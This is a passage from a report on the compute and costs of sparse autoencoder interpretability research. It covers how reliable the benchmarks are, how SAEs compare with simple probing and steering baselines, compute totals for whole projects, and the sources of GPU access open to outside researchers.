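Chanin also tested every copy of the SAEs saved at regular points during training. In a group of four SAEs with very different designs, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on when the tests removed 500 latents. At face value, this means that training made the SAEs worse. For two of the four, SCR also fell at its usual setting of ten latents.

Chanin treats the decline as a clear sign that the tests are faulty, but it could be partly real. Latents may become more specialised with training, which would make it harder to remove a broad concept with a fixed number of them. The artificial data are stronger evidence against SCR, because their true directions are known. His advice to avoid both SCR and TPP seems right. It also weakens one of SAEBench's main findings, because these were two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best.

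The audit's other group contained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random starts. Only 7 of 34 scores showed a difference between versions that he could confidently separate from chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's combined score and sae-probes with one and five latents. On several other scores, including sparse probing with one latent, a different version scored best for each of the three random starts.

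Testing the saved copies took 500 to 650 H100-hours, six to eight times the 84 that Chanin used to train the SAEs. The ratio is unusually high because he tested 244 copies of only 16 SAEs. Each copy took 2 to 2.7 H100-hours, so testing only the finished SAEs would have taken about 33 to 43 H100-hours, or roughly half the training time.

### What noise adds to the bill

Researchers can reduce noise by repeating a test and averaging the scores. With $S$ runs for each SAE, the smallest reliable difference becomes $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ shrinks a little as $S$ grows. For sparse probing with one latent, this difference falls from 0.035 with one run to 0.020 with three times as much testing and 0.013 with five times as much. The audit gives smaller multipliers for three and five runs, but they don't follow from its formula.

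Repeating a test doesn't remove the differences between random starts, so researchers also have to train several copies of each SAE. Suppose a student wants to compare two training rules for Gemma 2 2B at six sparsity levels, with three random starts each. That makes 36 SAEs:

| Work | Time on an RTX 3090 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train all 36 | 36 hours | $7 |
| Run SAEBench once on each | 69 hours | $14 |
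| Run SAEBench three times on each | 206 hours | $41 |
| Model calls for the three rounds | | $80–160 |

Three rounds of tests cost roughly 20 times as much as training. Dropping SCR and TPP saves only 8 of the 110 minutes per SAE. Dropping the automated interpretation test saves far more money, and Chanin found that this test distinguishes poorly between SAEs.

Testing takes less time relative to training when an SAE was trained on more text, because the extra text doesn't make the tests longer. One of Gemma Scope's 131K SAEs for Gemma 2 9B would take about 62 H100-hours to train from scratch. If its tests take 2.6 times as long as those in Chanin's audit, they need 5 to 7 H100-hours, about a tenth of the training time.

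### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary can do well on these tests and still be less useful than a simpler method. Chanin's audit summarises the main results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, labels contained errors, or the test data differed from the training data. On AxBench, steering with SAEs did worse than prompting and worse than steering with a direction found by subtracting one average activation from another. A Google DeepMind team reported similar results in 2025 on a safety-related probing task.

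SAEs do better against weaker baselines. In Chanin's runs, a probe on the single best latent of a Gemma Scope SAE had an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the SAE's width. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.65 for probing raw entries of the activation at the same layer. They also report that a supervised method scored 0.87 on RAVEL. The Gemma Scope SAEs in the audit scored about 0.70.

Random dictionaries help check the tests themselves. An SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, against 0.858 for the trained one, and 0.694 against 0.790 on automated interpretation. A user who saw only the random SAE's scores might think it was a mediocre dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited in the audit, report that random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretation, probing and editing. But Chanin's random SAE was clearly worse on all six tests, so the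 result may depend on which parts of the dictionary are random.

The main reply to the steering results is that many latents don't affect the output much, so researchers should select those that do. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests this by amplifying each latent and measuring how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2:

| Latents steered | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
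|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by an earlier method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents roughly doubles the scores, but they are still low. The study also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which would raise the average somewhat even if the selection rule were useless. Selection helps researchers who can choose among many latents, but it helps much less if they are studying one concept and its latent steers badly.

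Selection at least takes little compute. It needs one short forward pass per latent plus one for comparison, or about five and a half minutes for a 16K dictionary at 20 milliseconds a pass. The interpretability score would be a poor replacement for a steering test. Its rank correlation with steering was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering only about 65% of the time.

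#### What the baselines cost

Training a linear probe costs almost nothing. SAEBench uses 5,000 texts of up to 128 tokens for each probing task, or at most 640,000 tokens. Running Gemma 2 2B over them takes about 7 seconds of ideal H100 time, which costs less than a cent, and an ordinary computer can then fit the probe. Finding the steering direction costs just as little.

Comparing steering methods takes more compute, because each method has to generate text that a model then rates. Running a baseline through the same AxBench procedure would take about as long as evaluating another SAE, around 15 hours for Gemma 2 2B, plus $5 in model calls. A study of one concept needs about a hundredth of that.

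### How much checking a user needs

To show that a new training rule makes better dictionaries in general, researchers need to evaluate it at several sparsity levels, from several random starts and on a range of tests. Those who use a finished release usually make claims about only a few latents, so they can put most of their effort into checking those.

An average score for the dictionary is weak evidence about any one latent. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested latents from more than 600 SAEs and sorted them by their share of the total activation. A language model read a description of each latent and ranked three passages by how strongly it expected them to activate it. The model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares and 64.1% for the rest, compared with one time in six for random guessing.

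The gap is small, but it affects the latents that a researcher is most likely to see in an attribution graph. It was about 5 percentage points for Top-k SAEs, the type in Qwen-Scope, and not statistically significant for JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope. Zhang and Wang suspect that their JumpReLU result reflects the unusually large number of active latents in those SAEs, so it isn't a reliable guide for Gemma Scope users.

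They also found that dominant latents more often have near-duplicates. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The two are rarely active together, but their decoder directions are similar, and adding either had almost the same effect on the model's output. Ablating only one would therefore understate the effect. Finding such pairs requires only the released weights, and an H100 at ideal throughput could compare all the decoder directions in a 262K-latent dictionary for Gemma 3 27B in a second or two.

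For a study of 20 latents in Gemma 2 2B, a reasonable set of checks costs well under a dollar:

| Check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Measure reconstruction and loss on the study's own text, allowing for massive activations | 3 cents |
| Test the 20 descriptions on new passages | 3 cents |
| Look for near-duplicates of the 20 latents | Less than 1 cent |
| Fit a linear probe for the same concept | Less than 1 cent |

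Reading the passages on which the 20 latents are active takes longer than running any of these checks, and it is the part most worth doing by hand. The interventions that show whether the model uses a latent are additional work.

Users choosing between several released dictionaries for the same layer need broader scores, but they may not have to compute them. Karvonen and colleagues have published SAEBench results for Gemma Scope SAEs. When Chanin repeated the tests on one of these SAEs, eight of the nine scores he compared were within about 0.012 of the published ones. The exception was SCR with 500 latents.

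## What whole projects spend and what outsiders can obtain

Checking 20 latents costs less than a dollar, and many other single steps in a dictionary study are almost as cheap. But researchers repeat steps after they find bugs, try settings they later abandon, and train baselines for comparison. An outsider planning a study needs to know what a whole project costs, including the runs that never appear in the paper.

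Few papers report the compute used by the whole project. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors for the compute of each run, an estimate of the total, and whether the full project took more compute than the reported experiments. Some answers cover only part of this. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on a single GPU, gives the time and hardware for its main run and describes the other runs as using comparable compute. Readers have to count those runs to estimate a total.

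### A study that needed about $20 of GPU time

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can use the scores to train the chatbot. The team examined whether differences between people's preferences appear as separate directions in the model's activations. They split each user's direction into a part that all users share and a personal part.

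On two public datasets, the personal part did not improve predictions of which answer a user would prefer. The method worked on artificial users with known preferences, where a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. The negative result could be wrong for preferences that are weaker than those of the artificial users or that the model represents differently.

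The study used little compute because it ran the model only once per answer, for about 113,000 forward passes, and stored one vector each time, taken from the last token. The stored vectors take up at most 800 MB per dataset. The 301 later fits took about 15 hours in total on an ordinary processor. The GPU work took 10 to 15 hours on an NVIDIA A10G, a modest data-centre card, and cost less than $15, including unreported exploratory runs and a pass over one dataset that the team had to discard.

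Eldagla and colleagues also trained their own SAE, with 16,384 latents. One training run took about 15 minutes on an A100, and all the versions they tried took about three hours together. It is unclear whether the $15 includes those hours, but they would add only a few dollars. The arithmetic should take less than half a minute per run, so nearly all of the 15 minutes was overhead.

A free SAE might have worked instead, since the reward model is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Llama Scope covers. But the stored vectors come from the end of the model, where the earlier study of Dream-7B found that base-model SAEs transfer worst. Testing whether the free SAE worked on these vectors could easily have taken longer than training a new one.

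The SAE added little to the findings. It showed that the shared direction and the model's original scoring direction had only one or two of their top 50 latents in common. The team could already tell the directions were almost unrelated, because their cosine similarity was 0.01 on one dataset and 0.05 on the other.

The GPU bill also excludes the cost of the text that Anthropic's Claude models wrote for the experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 alone wrote about 2,400 responses. If they averaged 300 tokens each, they would cost $18 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, which is more than the cost of all the A10G time.

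### Studies of the training method

Researchers who propose a better way to train dictionaries need far more compute, because they have to train many SAEs to show that the method works. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, tested a penalty that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several latents. For two latents $i$ and $j$ with similar directions, it adds:

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\|z_i\|_2 + \|z_j\|_2\right)$$

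Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, and $z_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s weights across a batch of text. Suppose a concept has a weight of 3 on one token and 4 on another. If one latent handles both tokens, its vector has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If a separate latent handles each token, the lengths add up to $3 + 4 = 7$, so training favours the single latent. An ordinary penalty on the sum of the weights would be 7 in both cases.

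Training took 300 GPU-hours on an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same arithmetic speed. Most of the SAEs had 65,536 latents and were for Gemma 2 2B. The experiments included five types of SAE at four sparsity levels, repeated training from five random starts, and extra tests on other layers, other texts and two 8-billion-parameter models, for a total of more than 50 SAEs. Evaluating each SAE took about another hour, which added at least 50 GPU-hours.

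Across the five random starts, the penalty reduced the average absorption score from 0.19 to 0.07 without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs scored lower, at 0.04, but reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. The repeated starts were worth the extra compute because random variation often determines which of several similar SAEs scores best.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, used about 20 GPU-days on H100s, or 480 GPU-hours, including preliminary experiments. Their method averages the reconstruction error over every number of active latents from 1 to 128:

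$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128}\|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

The approximation $\hat{x}_j$ uses only the $j$ strongest latents. The user can choose the sparsity after training. On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE matched or beat SAEs trained separately with 32, 64 and 128 active latents, and each training step took no longer than with standard Top-k code.

This could greatly reduce the compute needed for a sparsity sweep. In the earlier example of six 131K SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, it would cut dictionary training from about 150 ideal H100-hours to 25. However, Balagansky and colleagues tested their method on only one model, which has 2 billion parameters.

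Their total also shows how much work a short paper can require. The main comparisons needed roughly 15 SAEs, each with 65,536 latents and trained on 1 billion tokens. Training them all would take about 30 H100-hours by the training formula. Even if training ran six times slower, it would account for less than half of the 480 hours. The rest probably went to preliminary experiments.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives times for single runs only. Training one SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on an A100 with 40 GB of memory, and evaluating it took 10 minutes. Two tables in the appendix compare ordinary and reweighted training at three layers of Pythia-160M and four of Llama 3 8B. Training those 14 SAEs would take about 336 A100-hours, not counting the SAEs in the main text.

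### Project totals compared

The table compares these projects with earlier ones that reported enough to estimate their total compute. It converts time on other GPUs to H100-hours using their relative speeds and leaves out payments for model calls.

| Project | Model size | Reported compute | Largest item | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Released dictionaries only** | | | | | |
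| Nainani and colleagues | 2B | 250 A40-hours | Steering | 40–50 | $120–150 |
| **Trained their own** | | | | | |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 8B | 10–15 A10G-hours and 3 A100-hours | Running the model | 2–3 | About $20, mostly from the actual bill |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.16B and 8B | At least 336 A100-hours | Training | At least 110 | At least $340 |
| Jin and colleagues | 2B, some 8B | 300 H800-hours and over 50 for testing | Training | At least 350 | At least $1,050 |
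| Balagansky and colleagues | 2B | 480 H100-hours | Not broken down | 480 | $1,440 |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 2B–9B | About 2,000 A800-hours | Steering tests | 670 | $2,000 |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 2B | 580–730 H100-hours | Testing | 580–730 | $1,700–2,200 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 4B | 1,000–1,200 H200-hours | Training | 1,000–1,200 | $3,000–3,600 |

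These figures can't show that free dictionaries reduce the compute a typical project uses. Only one project in the table relied entirely on released dictionaries, and papers on such projects seem to report totals less often. The two groups of projects also had different aims. Most of those that trained their own dictionaries were studying how to train or test dictionaries, so they would have needed new ones whatever was available.

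The share of compute used for training varied widely between projects. Training took about three-quarters of the listed hours in the sparsified-MLP study and up to 86% of the compute used by Jin and colleagues. In Chanin's audit and the October 2025 study of usefulness, the share was only about an eighth, because testing took most of the time. Even with a perfectly suitable free dictionary, those two projects would still have needed several hundred H100-hours.

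Most of the totals are probably too low. Chanin estimates that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used two to three times the itemised sum. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), which tests methods for describing activations in words and isn't a dictionary study, lists 2,996 GPU-hours on A100s and GH200s. Its compute statement calls this "a generous lower bound" and says the project most likely used far more.

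The cost total for the sparsified-MLP study leaves out exploratory runs, and applying Chanin's multiplier would raise it to between $6,000 and $10,800. A multiplier from one project is only a rough guide, but a researcher who budgets only for the runs in the planned paper will almost certainly run out of compute.

### Where outsiders can get compute

The smallest projects can run on free notebooks. Kaggle has in the past allowed about 30 GPU-hours a week, though quotas change, and Colab doesn't promise free users a fixed number of hours. A typical free card is NVIDIA's T4, which is 10 to 15 times slower than an H100, so 30 hours on a T4 provide only as much computation as two or three hours on an H100.

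The next table shows the cost of projects of different sizes at the H100 prices given earlier, which are $1.44 an hour for users of Caltech's cluster and $4.39 at Runpod.

| Project size | Free T4, 30 hours a week | One H100, running constantly | Caltech | Runpod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 H100-hours | 1–2 weeks | 3 hours | $4 | $13 |
| 45 H100-hours | 4–5 months | 2 days | $65 | $200 |
| 350 H100-hours | 2–3 years | 2 weeks | $500 | $1,500 |
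| 1,200 H100-hours | 8–12 years | 7 weeks | $1,700 | $5,300 |

A free notebook is therefore enough for a project like the reward-model study, if the model fits in memory. A student could also use one for the early stages of a planning study, then rent a faster card for the main steering runs. Training 50 wide SAEs on a T4 makes no sense when a few hundred dollars of cluster time would finish the job in weeks.

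Researchers can also combine several sources of compute. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), which is not a dictionary study, used about 150 GPU-hours on Kaggle's T4s and small cards from the cloud provider Modal. Another 100 hours of training ran on an Apple M4 Pro. The project later moved to H100s, where a set of 81 runs took about 45 hours. The 150 hours are an estimate because nobody kept the times of individual runs.

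#### Shared access to large models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US academic service, runs large open models on shared GPUs. Researchers write an experiment on their own computers, send it to the service and get back the values they requested. They don't have to hold the model in their own computers' memory, which is the main obstacle with a 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 140 GB.

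Remote access suits ablation and patching, where a researcher may need only a few numbers from each run. It suits dictionary training less well. In Llama models with 70 billion parameters, one layer's activations are 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB in 16-bit precision. Activations from one layer take up 33 GB for two million tokens, which is a manageable download, but 8.2 TB for 500 million.

NDIF is also of limited use for work with free dictionaries, because the largest model in the main releases has 35 billion parameters and fits on one 80 GB card. Researchers without such a card would benefit if NDIF hosted the model they needed. For a handful of prompts, Neuronpedia is simpler because it already has the dictionaries loaded.

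#### Clusters, grants and fellowships

University clusters suit projects that need a few hundred to a few thousand H100-hours, as most projects that trained their own dictionaries did. Jin and colleagues, for example, acknowledge support from the Public Computing Cloud at Renmin University of China. Access usually requires a post at the university or a collaborator who has one, so independent researchers without either have to rent compute.

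A fairly small grant can cover GPU rental. At $3 an hour, the $4,025 that McGrath raised on Manifund would buy about 1,340 H100-hours, enough for the itemised compute of any project in the table of totals. It would not cover the larger projects if their true totals were two or three times the itemised figures.

Fellowships can support the researcher as well as the computing. Eldagla and colleagues worked in the PRISM AI Safety Research Fellowship, with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI and other long-term problems. Chanin had support from a British research council and from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

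### What runs out first

Memory is usually the first limit for someone with only a free notebook. The reward model in the $20 study takes 16 GB in 16-bit precision, slightly more than the 15 GB on one of Colab's cards. The total compute would fit within a week or two of free use, but the model would not load without compression or a second card. Renting an A10G, which has 24 GB, solves the problem for a few dollars.

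Memory requirements also depend on how researchers run a job. Jin and colleagues needed up to 65 GB to train their SAEs and 50 GB to test reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on a 24 GB RTX 3090, although their SAEs had only a quarter as many latents. Zhang and Wang studied more than 600 SAEs on four older cards with 24 GB each. Smaller batches can often make a job fit, but the job then takes longer.

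On a shared cluster, jobs can wait longer than they run. Suppose a project needs 50 six-hour training runs, and each job waits 12 hours in the queue. A researcher who submits all 50 together might have the results within days, but one who looks at each result before choosing the next run would spend 25 days waiting and 12.5 days computing. Exploratory work mostly proceeds one run at a time, so a rented card that starts immediately can be worth its higher price early in a project.

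GPU-hours matter most for studies that compare many dictionaries. Even Chanin, who had funding, scaled back his evaluation of deliberately damaged SAEs "for compute reasons", using 200 latents for automated interpretation instead of the usual 1,000 and fewer datasets for two other tests. The effects were large enough to show up anyway, but the smaller tests could have missed smaller differences between SAEs.

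Staff time costs more than computing in most of these projects. A month of a researcher's time, at an assumed stipend of $5,000, costs as much as about 1,670 H100-hours at $3 each, more than any itemised total in the table. Nanda's $55,000 for several months of SAE research was over five times what McGrath had requested for compute.

Some of that time goes to finding faults in code, as it did in the reward-model study. Eldagla and colleagues found two in the public code for the method they were comparing with theirs. One made the code format preferred and rejected answers differently, so a model could tell them apart by their punctuation. With both faults corrected, the older method's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. A formatting fault had also spoiled the discarded pass over one dataset, and repeating that pass cost at most a few dollars. To find the faults, someone had to doubt a result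 that looked excellent and read through the code.
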